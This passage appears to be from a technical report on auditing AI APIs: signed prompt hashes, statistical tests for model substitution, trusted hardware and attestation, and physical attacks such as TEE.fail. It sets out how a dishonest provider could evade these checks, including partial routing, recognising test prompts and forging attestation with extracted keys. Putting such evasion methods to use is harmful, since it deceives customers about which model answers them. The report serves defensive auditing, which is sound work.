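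Because of the salt, a leaked prompt can't be checked against c unless the salt leaks too. A provider could leave the salt out, since nobody can guess a prompt of several thousand words from scratch. But if an earlier version is public and the new one differs by a single word, outsiders could try likely changes until the hash matched.

Prompts that contain the time or a user's details would produce a different hash for every conversation. The provider can avoid this by committing separately to the fixed core, each feature block and the template for personal details, as entries in a Merkle tree. It could then reveal, for instance, the rules for web search and keep the rest private.

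When the hash is computed also matters. If xAI had computed hashes by hand from its GitHub files in July 2025, they would have matched the clean prompt and would not have revealed the offending sentence. Software that hashed the final text just before the model read it would have produced a value that matched no published version, and users could have noticed the mismatch before xAI gave any explanation.

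No major provider appears to publish signed hashes of its system prompts. These would take almost no computation, but a dishonest provider could sign the hash of one prompt and run another. Exposing that would require a leak, an employee willing to testify, or trusted hardware that measures the prompt itself. A hash of the prompt also would not have revealed the steering vectors and extra training that Anthropic planned for Fable 5, because those change the model without changing its prompt.

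## Statistical tests of which model is answering

Two models given the same prompt produce words with different probabilities, so an outside auditor can look for model substitution without the provider's help. The auditor collects answers from the API and from a trusted reference copy of the advertised model, then uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

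The test can flag an honest service or miss a dishonest one. The auditor fixes the acceptable rate of false alarms in advance, usually at 5%. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real substitution.

### Counting matching words

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference between two sets of answers with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function that scores how alike two answers are. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. With P for the reference and Q for the API,

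MMD = k(P, P) + k(Q, Q) − 2k(P, Q),

where each k is the average score over pairs of different answers. If the API runs the reference model, answers match across the two sets about as often as within them, and the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose the reference model answers a question twice, with "use lodash here" and "use lodash instead", and the API answers it with "try lodash instead" and "try underscore instead". If each word is one token, the two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two API answers. The four pairs of one reference answer and one API answer match in 1, 0, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

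To judge whether 2 is a large value, the auditor shuffles the answers and recalculates. Four answers can form two pairs in three ways, and the other two ways give −1. The true grouping gives the highest of the three values, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are too few to support a conclusion.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In simulations with five open-weight models, they tried to detect watermarking and several kinds of quantisation (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation). The median statistical power was 77.4%.

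That figure comes from comparing tokens. Commercial APIs often return plain text, so an auditor has to compare characters, which is harder. With Llama 3.1 8B as the advertised model, the character test always detected a swap to GPT-4o mini or to a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. It detected a swap to the larger Llama 3.1 70B in 75% of cases, but a swap to an 8-bit version of the 8B model in only 7%, barely more than the false alarm rate.

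In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. An endpoint passed if its answers fitted either the full-precision weights or the common 16-bit version. Eleven failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

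Some of the differences were large. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's answers were less varied than they should have been, and a lower temperature could explain that without any change of model. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

### Testing with ordinary requests

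Gao and colleagues' test sends each prompt about ten times. A provider could notice the repetition and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the API only once.

1. The auditor takes an ordinary prompt from a collection of real conversations, sends it once to the API and runs it 100 times on a private reference copy.
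2. The reference model scores all 101 answers. At each position it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the auditor notes the rank of the token that the answer used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of unexpected words gets a high score.
3. The auditor calculates what share of the reference answers scored lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random. This is the answer's percentile.
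4. After 100 prompts, the auditor checks whether the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the advertised model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so every percentile is equally likely. A different model tends to choose words that the reference model finds less likely, and the percentiles bunch together. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

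ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²,

where n is the number of prompts and r_i is the i-th smallest percentile. Four evenly spaced percentiles (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02. Four that bunch near the top (0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95) give 0.66.

The auditor needs computing time to generate the 10,000 reference answers, but the provider sees only 100 unrelated requests. A customer could in principle run the test on answers it has already received, so the provider would have no test traffic to recognise.

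Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods with 100 API calls each, averaging the power over every mixture from no substitution to complete substitution. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test averaged 39% and MMD 21%. The gap was smaller for Mistral (59% against 50%) and smallest for Llama (64% against 63%). When the researchers added a hidden jailbreak prompt instead, the rank test averaged between 86% and 90%. Neither method reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

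Zhu and colleagues did not test the method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model only for prompts on which the cheaper model tends to produce unusual words.

### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used these habits as a fingerprint to identify models. He gave 165 models ten small tasks, such as naming a colour, an animal or a city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for 40 combinations of task and language. Collecting all of the roughly 326,000 answers cost $34.44.

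To check an endpoint, the auditor asks some of these questions repeatedly and compares the answer frequencies with a stored fingerprint of the advertised model. The auditor measures the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. For a single question, the median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

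The auditor then has to choose a cut-off. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where false alarms and misses are equally common. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with eight. The smaller audit takes only about 120 one-word answers, about 15 for each combination.

These error rates are low enough for screening but too high to support an accusation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 endpoints run the wrong model. At an error rate of 7.3%, the test would flag about 19 of them, along with about 72 that run the right model. Roughly four out of five flagged endpoints would be false positives, so an auditor would have to follow up with a longer test.

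The method also requires the model to answer without reasoning first, so Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning he couldn't switch off. This requirement limits the method's use on some of the most capable models.

A provider could learn to spot the questions. Bruckner points out that an auditor can rephrase them endlessly, but he leaves it to later work to test whether the fingerprint survives rephrasing. He also argues that a provider able to imitate a model's answers to any such question would more or less have to run that model. This may be too optimistic, since *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites research in which a weaker model, after some extra training, passed as a stronger one in fingerprint tests.

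### What Cai and colleagues could not detect

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for model substitutions a provider could make that the tests available at the time would miss. Most of the tests failed to detect quantised models.

The first test used classifiers trained on 10,000 examples per version to tell four models' answers from those of their 8-bit versions. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking the models what they were didn't help either. They often named their family and developer correctly, but they answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision correctly, and a hidden system prompt could usually make a model identify itself as a different one.

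MMD also did badly. On the smaller models, its power to detect an 8-bit version stayed below 20% even when every answer came from that version. It worked better on 70B models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version and the rest were genuine, its power fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

Exact comparison failed for a different reason. A model that always picks its most likely next token should give the same answer every time, but across 100 prompts, no commercial API's output exactly matched that of the same model on the researchers' own machine. Processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware, the software and the order of additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ.

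Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which are the model's estimates of how likely each token was. Cai and colleagues found these the strongest signal available to software tests, since even quantisation changes them. But rounding also changes them, and a provider can stop returning them. In March 2025, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock did not return them.

The substitutions that are hardest to detect often do the least damage. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. Some losses were larger, such as the smaller Llama 3 8B's drop from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems.

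Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably audit a determined provider, and they recommended trusted hardware. Later tests have done little to change that conclusion for detecting quantisation, but it now looks too pessimistic for detecting when a provider routes some requests to a different model.

### Swapping one request in ten

A provider that sends a fraction ε of requests to a cheaper model R and the rest to the advertised model P produces the mixture

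Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

If ε is 10%, one answer in ten comes from the substitute, so the average of any measurement moves only a tenth of the way from its value under P to its value under R. MMD squares this difference, so the result is a hundredth of what complete substitution would produce. The auditor therefore needs roughly 100 times as many answers to distinguish it from chance, or about 25,000 for a test that needed 250 to detect a complete swap.

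The auditor can do much better if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the advertised model would never give, because one such answer is enough to detect the substitution. If the substitute handles a share ε of requests and gives such an answer in a share q of those, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − εq)ⁿ. For q = 50% and ε = 10%, this chance drops below 5% after 59 requests.

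The table compares this with a case where both models give the same answers at different rates. The advertised model answers 42 in 30% of cases and the substitute does so in 50%. The figures are for a 95% chance of detection. The last column also allows a 5% false alarm rate and assumes the auditor knows the advertised model's rate exactly.

| Requests swapped | Half the substitute's answers are giveaways | The substitute only says 42 more often |
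|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 requests | About 60 |
| 10% | 59 requests | About 5,800 |
| 1% | 598 requests | About 570,000 |

When the swapped share falls by a factor of ten, the number of queries needed to detect the swap grows about tenfold with giveaways and about a hundredfold without them. Real models fall in between. Zhang, Zhang and Qin asked commercial models for random strings and mixed the answers to simulate swaps. For pairs of models that were fairly easy to tell apart, swaps of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% took roughly 8, 16, 32 and 64 queries to find, which is close to the pattern with giveaways. These numbers measure how well the evidence separates honest from mixed traffic. Their working audit, which also has to keep false alarms low, used 80 queries and caught a 30% swap 85% of the time.

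Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use ordinary answers to test whether an API is running the advertised model. They run the advertised model on their own machine and measure how surprising each API answer is under that model. They then adjust the temperature in this calculation until the batch as a whole looks normal, which removes the effect of many harmless settings, and count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.

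In one test, the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and each answer had at most 30 tokens. The table shows how often the method detected a 10% swap.

| Substitute | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 53% | 83% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 19% | 33% | 62% |

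Longer answers usually improved detection. With up to 400 tokens per answer, the method detected the previous release 69% of the time after 200 requests and 93% after 400. But when that release ran on its developer's own platform instead of an outside host, the method almost never detected it from long answers, regardless of the number of requests.

A customer should therefore be able to detect when a provider sends a tenth of its traffic to a quite different model, at least if the provider doesn't recognise the test. The customer is less likely to detect the switch if that traffic goes to last year's version of the same model.

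### Closed models have no independent reference

Mei and colleagues could score answers themselves because the model's weights were public. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, genuine answers normally come only from the developer's API or a cloud company the developer has authorised.

Statistical tests are good enough for checking a reseller, or relay. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare a relay with the official API by repeatedly asking both to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list. They tested 16 models, including the closed GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and detected most cases in which a relay had completely replaced the model, using 250 requests spread over five questions. Once they had stored the official answers, an audit cost less than five cents.

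A relay that swaps the model on only some requests is harder to catch. *KBF* (2026) tests models with questions at the edge of their knowledge. When a comparable model replaced Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.4, the relay had to swap 34–75% of requests before one round of testing caught it 95% of the time. A second round lowered this range to 22–55%.

None of these tests can establish whether the official API runs the model its developer advertised. Suppose a developer launches a closed model at 16-bit precision and secretly switches to a 4-bit version in June. An auditor who saved answers in May can show that something changed. If the developer used the 4-bit version from the first day, the auditor has no earlier sample to compare it with, and the API will pass every later test. A reseller that forwards requests unchanged to this API will also pass.

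A difference between two hosts is similarly ambiguous. Bruckner found a divergence of 0.392 between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI. The median divergence was 0.227 for the same model on different hosts and 0.463 for different models. The two services differed somehow, but the divergence isn't enough to determine which one customers should regard as the real GPT-4, or whether the weights differed.

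Evidence that a model was substituted is stronger when the answers match those of another known model, as they did for "GPT-5" at two shadow APIs. Bruckner similarly found that Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own model, was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. He presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

### Honest hosts that fail

Hosts choose their own numerical precision, serving software and default settings, and each choice can affect the answers. Processing several customers' requests in one batch also changes the rounding, as can an update to the serving software.

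A formatting difference alone can cause MMD to flag a model. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's API, MMD flagged it every time. The API was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, MMD flagged the model only 21% of the time. The missing space had little effect on the rank test.

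Collecting more answers doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. MMD and the rank test check whether two distributions are identical, and those of two honest hosts seldom are. With enough data, a sensitive test will flag nearly every host. Zhang, Zhang and Qin could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same open-weight model. Zhou and colleagues' definition of an honest service avoids this by allowing a tolerance, but someone still has to choose its size.

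Mei and colleagues set their threshold by experiment. They ran the advertised model under 16 to 19 configurations they considered legitimate, including different temperatures, penalties for repeated words, a default system prompt and lower-precision weights. They raised the threshold until an honest host using any one of these configurations would fail at most 5% of the time. On 26 ordinary commercial endpoints, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When they left out the configurations with penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time.

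This tolerance makes swaps harder to detect. Once MMD and the rank test had to allow for the same configurations, neither could detect a 10% swap in 200 short answers. The list also defines what counts as cheating. Because it includes 4-bit weights, the test isn't meant to catch a host that serves a 4-bit version, although a customer who paid for full precision might well object. One host that openly adds its own system prompt still failed the test most of the time.

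Miao and colleagues warn that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from a hidden prompt, an added search tool or some other change in the service. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the host about its precision, prompts and settings.

### How developers check outside hosts

A company that publishes a model's weights has its own reason to care how others run it, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes an open-source tool that the Chinese company Moonshot AI offers for checking hosts of its Kimi K2 models. The tool focuses on tool calls, such as the command to install lodash, where a small mistake can stop an agent from working.

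EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents an adapted version of a test that sends a fixed set of conversations to the host and compares the responses with saved ones from Moonshot's API. The adapted version uses 2,000 conversations, half of the original set. It first checks whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases as the official model, then whether each call has the required format.

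The first check produces an F1 score, which is lowered by both missing and unnecessary calls. Suppose Moonshot's API calls a tool in 1,000 conversations and the host does so in 900, with 850 conversations in common. The score is 2 × 850 / (1,000 + 900), or about 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs of the same model can disagree, so an honest host may score somewhat below 1.

A low score often has an innocent cause. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used the verifier to find out why Kimi K2's tool calls were failing on vLLM, widely used software for running models. Part of the fix was updating the chat template, the file that turns a list of messages into the single text that the model reads. A host with the right weights and an old template would have failed the check. Comparing tool calls shows more directly what needs fixing than an identity test, which might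 have led the developer to suspect the model.

The verifier is better at catching careless hosts than dishonest ones, because its prompts are public and a host could recognise them and forward them to Moonshot's own API. Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it competes with the hosts it tests. Anyone can rerun the tests, which makes it harder for Moonshot to misreport a rival's score, but Moonshot still supplies the saved answers that define a correct result.

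## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Statistical tests often miss a model stored at lower precision, and a provider's signature is reliable only if the provider is honest. Trusted hardware offers another way to check which software is running. The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement that identifies this software to a distant client.

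On a server, the TEE usually holds a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares the physical machine with others. The main technologies for this, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, encrypt the virtual machine's memory and isolate that virtual machine from the software that manages the server.

### From the chip's key to an encrypted channel

Suppose a model runs in such a virtual machine on an AMD processor, and the developer's agent checks it before sending the files from the failing build. Meta's technical guide *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains how AMD's chips make the key and the measurement. The remaining steps follow the usual design.

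1. *The key.* Each processor has a unique secret fused into it. A small security processor on the chip combines this secret with the version numbers of the firmware to produce a signing key. Older firmware produces a different key, so an unpatched machine can't pass for a patched one.
2. *The measurement.* As the virtual machine loads, the chip hashes the memory pages that contain its software, along with data about those pages. In simplified form, each component c_i updates a running value, m_i = H(m_(i−1) ‖ c_i). The final value, m, depends on every component and on their order.
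3. *The report.* The software in the virtual machine creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. The agent sends a nonce n. The chip signs a report that contains m, the firmware version v and the value H(n ‖ pk), where pk is the new public key.
4. *The check.* The agent verifies the signature, follows the chip's certificates up to AMD's own public key, recomputes H(n ‖ pk), and compares m and v with values it already accepts.
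5. *The channel.* The agent opens an encrypted connection and requires the other end to prove that it has the private key for pk.

The nonce prevents a provider from saving a report from the approved software and reusing it after switching to something else. Without the last step, a router could forward a genuine report but end the encrypted connection on its own machine, where it could read and rewrite all the traffic.

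The launch measurement covers only what the machine loads at launch, so Cai and colleagues extend it in stages. The hardware measures the operating system's core, its start-up settings and a small set of start-up files. A program in those files checks the disk, which holds the rest of the system and the software that runs the model. That software hashes the model's weights when it loads them. Cai and colleagues built a Llama 3 8B endpoint this way and published its measurement alongside links to the start-up files. Each stage depends on the one before it, so a flaw in an early stage can undermine all the later ones.

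### Adding the GPU

The virtual machine runs on the main processor, but the model's arithmetic happens on a GPU with its own memory and firmware. Nvidia's GPUs have had a confidential mode since the Hopper generation. In Meta's system, the virtual machine obtains Nvidia's expected measurements of the GPU's firmware and drivers. It then requests a signed report from the GPU, validates it and compares the reported measurements with the expected ones. If any differ, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise it opens an encrypted connection to the GPU, so the host can't alter data in transit.

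The code that checks the GPU is part of the software in the virtual machine, so the processor's measurement covers it. A client that knows this code can therefore rely on the processor's report alone. The client can also check both chips itself. The security company CENSUS did this on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, using Intel's and Nvidia's attestation services.

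The GPU side has weaker protection. Meta acknowledges that the Hopper GPU's memory and the NVLink connections between GPUs are unencrypted. To protect the data, it relies partly on the chip's packaging, the speed of these connections and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation supports encrypted links, which matter most for the largest models because they need many GPUs. Meta discusses only attackers who read the data, but someone who could also write to a link might change the model's output without changing any measurement.

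### Connecting the hash to inspected code

Once the check succeeds, the agent knows that the server loaded software with the hash m. This gives little assurance unless someone has examined that software, because the check can also confirm the hash of a program that swaps package names.

Reproducible builds let outsiders check for themselves that m matches the public source code. Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, because the tools insert times, folder names and other details. If the publisher removes these differences, anyone can compile the source, hash the result and compare it with m. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), Intel provides reproducible builds and extensive documentation for its TDX modules, but the quality of such disclosures varies widely. A provider can instead publish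 the compiled programs, which take researchers longer to analyze, or show the source to an auditor in confidence, which requires users to trust the auditor.

The client also has to know which measurements to accept. If the provider sends each client a private list, it can add the measurement of a special software version to one client's list. A public log prevents this, as long as clients accept only measurements in the log and everyone sees the same log. The provider can still release bad software, but it has to do so where researchers can find it.

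Someone also has to keep reviewing the serving software as it changes. A provider that updates it every week produces 52 versions a year, and one change to a prompt file could matter more to the developer than thousands of changed lines elsewhere.

### The failing build inside a TEE

If the agent's encrypted channel ends inside the provider's trusted execution environment (TEE), a router between them can't read the data it carries. The router can block a command to install the lodash package, for example, but it can't change the package name without the agent detecting it.

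Many routers have to read requests to convert formats or choose a model. Such a router needs its own TEE, the approach Xie and colleagues take. The agent verifies the router's attestation, and the router's measured software has to verify the provider's. If the provider offers no attestation, the protection ends at the router.

The table shows which of four components the user needs measured: the weights, the system prompt, the router and the summariser (the model that writes the reasoning summary). The router needs measuring only if it can read the traffic. The serving software, which assembles the context, runs the model and returns the answer, needs measuring in every case.

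| Alteration | Which of the four to measure | What the measurements still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | System prompt and router | Text planted in a file that the agent reads, or added by the client |
| Edited context | Router | Edits by the client |
| Model substitution | Weights and router | A closed model that never matched its description |
| Reduced or replaced reasoning | System prompt, router and summariser | The model's own decision to reason less |
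| Rewritten output | Router, plus the summariser if the user relies on the summary | Changes by the client before it displays or runs anything |
| Record edited afterwards | None of them is enough | Everything, unless someone signs and keeps the exchange |

A provider can easily leave the system prompt out of the measurement m by accident. If the prompt is a file in the virtual machine's starting software, any edit to it changes m. But if the provider sends the prompt to the running machine as ordinary data, m stays the same whatever the prompt contains. In that case, the serving software has to hash the final text before the model reads it and include that hash in a signed statement.

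A hash of the weights can also miss changes to how the model runs. The serving software could hash the 16-bit weights and then convert them to 4 bits to save memory, so attestation needs to measure the precision setting as well. The steering vectors that Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5 would also have left the hash unchanged. An inspector would have had to find the code that applied them, and the vectors would have needed their own hash.

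Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open-weight model. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues suggest treating the name as an alias for one particular hash, which users can check without seeing the weights. This would expose a later switch to a 4-bit version, but not one that the developer had used from the start, unless an auditor examined the weights.

The summariser has its own weights and instructions, and may run on a different machine. Attestation can cover several models, as in Meta's design. The user's device attests a TEE in Meta's system, and a program called the orchestrator connects to the models over further attested channels and combines their results. The device depends on the orchestrator's code to do the later checks correctly.

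Like TLS, an attested channel doesn't give the developer proof to show anyone else. To provide such proof, the TEE would have to sign a hash of the request and response with its attested private key. If the developer kept that signature and the attestation report, an auditor could later check what the measured software returned.

A TEE around the model does not cover the client, so it would not have revealed the changes that degraded Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

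### What the protection costs

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one H100 GPU running Llama 3 8B.

| Measurement | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% slower |
| Time to first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% slower |
| Output, one request | 117 tokens a second | 99 tokens a second | 15% lower |
| Output, 64 requests at once | 971 tokens a second | 943 tokens a second | 3% lower |

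The last row matters most to a busy provider, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token. The provider would need about 3% more GPUs to make up for the loss. The 6 to 11 millisecond delay before the first token is too short for a developer to notice.

The overhead may be even smaller for larger models. Zhou and colleagues cite research on Hopper GPUs that found an overhead below 7% for most requests, approaching zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPU, and a large model does more computing for each byte it transfers. But Cai and colleagues tested only a single GPU, so their figures don't include the overhead of encrypting links between GPUs. They also leave out the staff time needed to publish software and support outside inspection, which may well be the larger expense.

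### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple, Meta and Google built the best-known deployments to protect privacy. Their assistants need to process personal messages and other data on large servers, and the companies want to assure users that their staff can't read this data. Integrity is largely a by-product, because the same attested software and encrypted channels also stop outsiders from changing the data.

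Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains attestations from a small group of servers. It encrypts the request only for those whose measurements match a release in Apple's public log. The encrypted part includes the prompt, the chosen model and the settings, so the equipment that routes the request can't change them unnoticed. The code and the model files on each server have the same integrity protection.

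A third party relays the user's requests to hide their network address, and the device authorises each request with a credential that doesn't identify the user. This makes it hard for an attacker to send a particular person's requests to a compromised server. The main purpose is privacy, but it also protects people from answers altered specifically for them.

Outsiders can inspect much of Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking that the log is consistent, downloading each release and running it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. The company pays up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code.

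A device can trust a release before any outsider has seen it, because Apple adds the release's measurement to the log first and then has up to 90 days to publish the software. If Apple logged a malicious release, researchers could eventually find it, but after devices had already used it. The research tools also run demonstration models, so outsiders probably can't learn much from them about the model that answers real requests.

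Published software can still contain serious flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports one in the program that sets up Apple's servers. The flaw could have let an attacker write files with full system privileges while a server was starting. An affected server would still have matched its public measurement, because the flaw was in the approved software. The researcher found it with Apple's own tools and received $150,000.

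In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to machines in Google's data centres that use Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps control of the software and will publish all of it for inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that manages each server. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

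### Meta and Google

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have an AI summarise unread messages or suggest wording. The user's device compares the server's measurements with a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, so Meta would need Cloudflare's help to show one user a different log. The published measurements cover model weights as well as programs, so Meta shouldn't be able to swap in an unlisted model unnoticed. However, Meta hasn't built this for developers. Users also can't tell from a correct hash what the weights do.

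Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Gemini models, but its first release gave outsiders less to verify. Google publishes the hashes of its server programs before they handle traffic. It then attests the servers internally, comparing them with its own reference values, and gives a secret key to those that pass. The user's device accepts servers that have this key. An outsider could therefore see which programs Google listed, but had to trust Google's claim that the servers ran them. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release, to reduce "the potential threat of undiscoverable modification".

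Google commissioned an audit from NCC Group (2025), which examined the design but noted limits in its coverage of several components. One was the attestation between front-end servers and the part that runs the model, which matters a great deal for detecting model substitution. According to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its controls for preparing servers, for the period from May 2025 to April 2026. Audits like these can cover people and procedures that no chip can measure, but they describe a past period, whereas attestation describes the server that is about to answer.

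All three systems initially deleted the user's data once the request or session ended. This protects privacy and leaves less stored context to alter, but it also leaves no server-side record for a later dispute. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google plans to keep a memory on its servers that would be available across a user's devices. Google would then need to show that nobody had edited the memory between sessions or restored an old version, which a measurement of the software alone can't do.

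Users also have to trust the software that performs the check. Apple writes the phone software that verifies Apple's servers, and Meta writes the WhatsApp app that verifies Meta's. Either company could secretly release an update that skips the check. Many researchers examine this software and might notice if everyone received such an update, but most users can't tell whether their own copy performs the check.

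### What a developer can use

A developer can rent a confidential virtual machine and run an open-weight model in it for a coding agent, but can't simply connect the agent to WhatsApp's servers. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists confidential computing products from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google was offering a preview of confidential machines with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which cost less than the H100. The certificate company DigiCert supplies attestation that doesn't depend on Google's verification.

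In this arrangement the developer chooses the weights, the system prompt and the serving software, and so knows what the measurement should be. The cloud company owns the hardware but has little to gain from swapping the developer's model. However, the developer gives up the convenience of an API and has to keep the serving software up to date.

Closed models are harder to verify because only the company that owns the weights can run them in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and let customers check its attestation. Zhou and colleagues call this the decisive limitation. OpenGradient's gateway runs in trusted hardware, but the gateway's attestation can't show which model behind it wrote the command to install lodash.

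### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on these technologies that require physical access to the server. All three use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extended this kind of attack to DDR5, which current servers use. SecurityWeek reports that the ordinary electronic parts for TEE.fail's interposer cost less than $1,000.

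The attack works because Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, which according to SC Media means that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker can use these repetitions to recover secrets. The researchers extracted keys from both companies' TEEs, including attestation keys from some machines that were fully updated and officially in good standing.

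Someone who steals a processor's attestation key can sign a report with any measurement, so the report no longer shows what is running. GPU attestation fails too, because it relies on the virtual machine to connect a genuine GPU to the right software, and an attacker with the processor's key can fake the virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the extracted keys let an attacker run AI workloads with no TEE protection.

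The manufacturers had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) replied that TEE.fail didn't change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD also published a notice, and SC Media reports that neither company planned a fix. This position is defensible for a chip sold to cloud companies, whose customers mostly worry about hackers and other tenants, but it is much less reassuring for a customer who suspects the cloud company itself.

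### When the suspect owns the machine

These attacks are hard for an outside attacker or a dishonest router operator to use, because neither can normally enter the provider's data centre. Attestation therefore still protects the developer's lodash command from both. The router's operator can open the router's own attested machines if it runs them itself, but usually can't if it rents them from a cloud company. To check that the machines belong to the cloud company, the developer would need a trusted list of the company's chips, because an ordinary attestation report identifies a chip but doesn't show which building it is in.

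The provider has none of the intruder's difficulties, because it owns the building, employs the engineers and can take a server apart in private. If it wanted to serve a 4-bit model as the 16-bit original, it could extract the attestation key from one chip using parts costing under $1,000. It could then run the cheaper model on ordinary servers, saving more money with every request, and sign a report for each client with the approved measurement. Every step of the client's check would succeed, because the nonce is fresh, the certificates lead to AMD or Intel, and the channel uses the key named in the report.

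A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only if someone discovers the theft. One possible sign is a chip that seems to answer far more requests than one server could handle. Clients could look for this by comparing the identities of the chips that sign their reports. However, a provider could spread requests across keys extracted from several chips, and privacy measures may hide the chips' identities.

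Apple takes physical attackers more seriously than Intel does. It photographs the parts of each server for its own data centres at high resolution, seals the machine and activates a switch that detects tampering. An outside observer monitors another inspection before the server goes into use. These measures should make it difficult for a supplier or a few employees to tamper with many servers. They are less convincing as protection against tampering by Apple itself, because Apple runs the process and chooses the observer.

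Control of the machines at Google is split differently. Google owns the hardware and Apple controls the software, so neither company can do everything alone. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine in the system. For the most sensitive components, it bases attestation on hardware from at least two independent manufacturers, so stealing one Intel key would not be enough to pass. Apple's announcement doesn't name the pairs of manufacturers. If one of the two were Google, with its Titan chip, a dishonest Google would have to defeat only the other.

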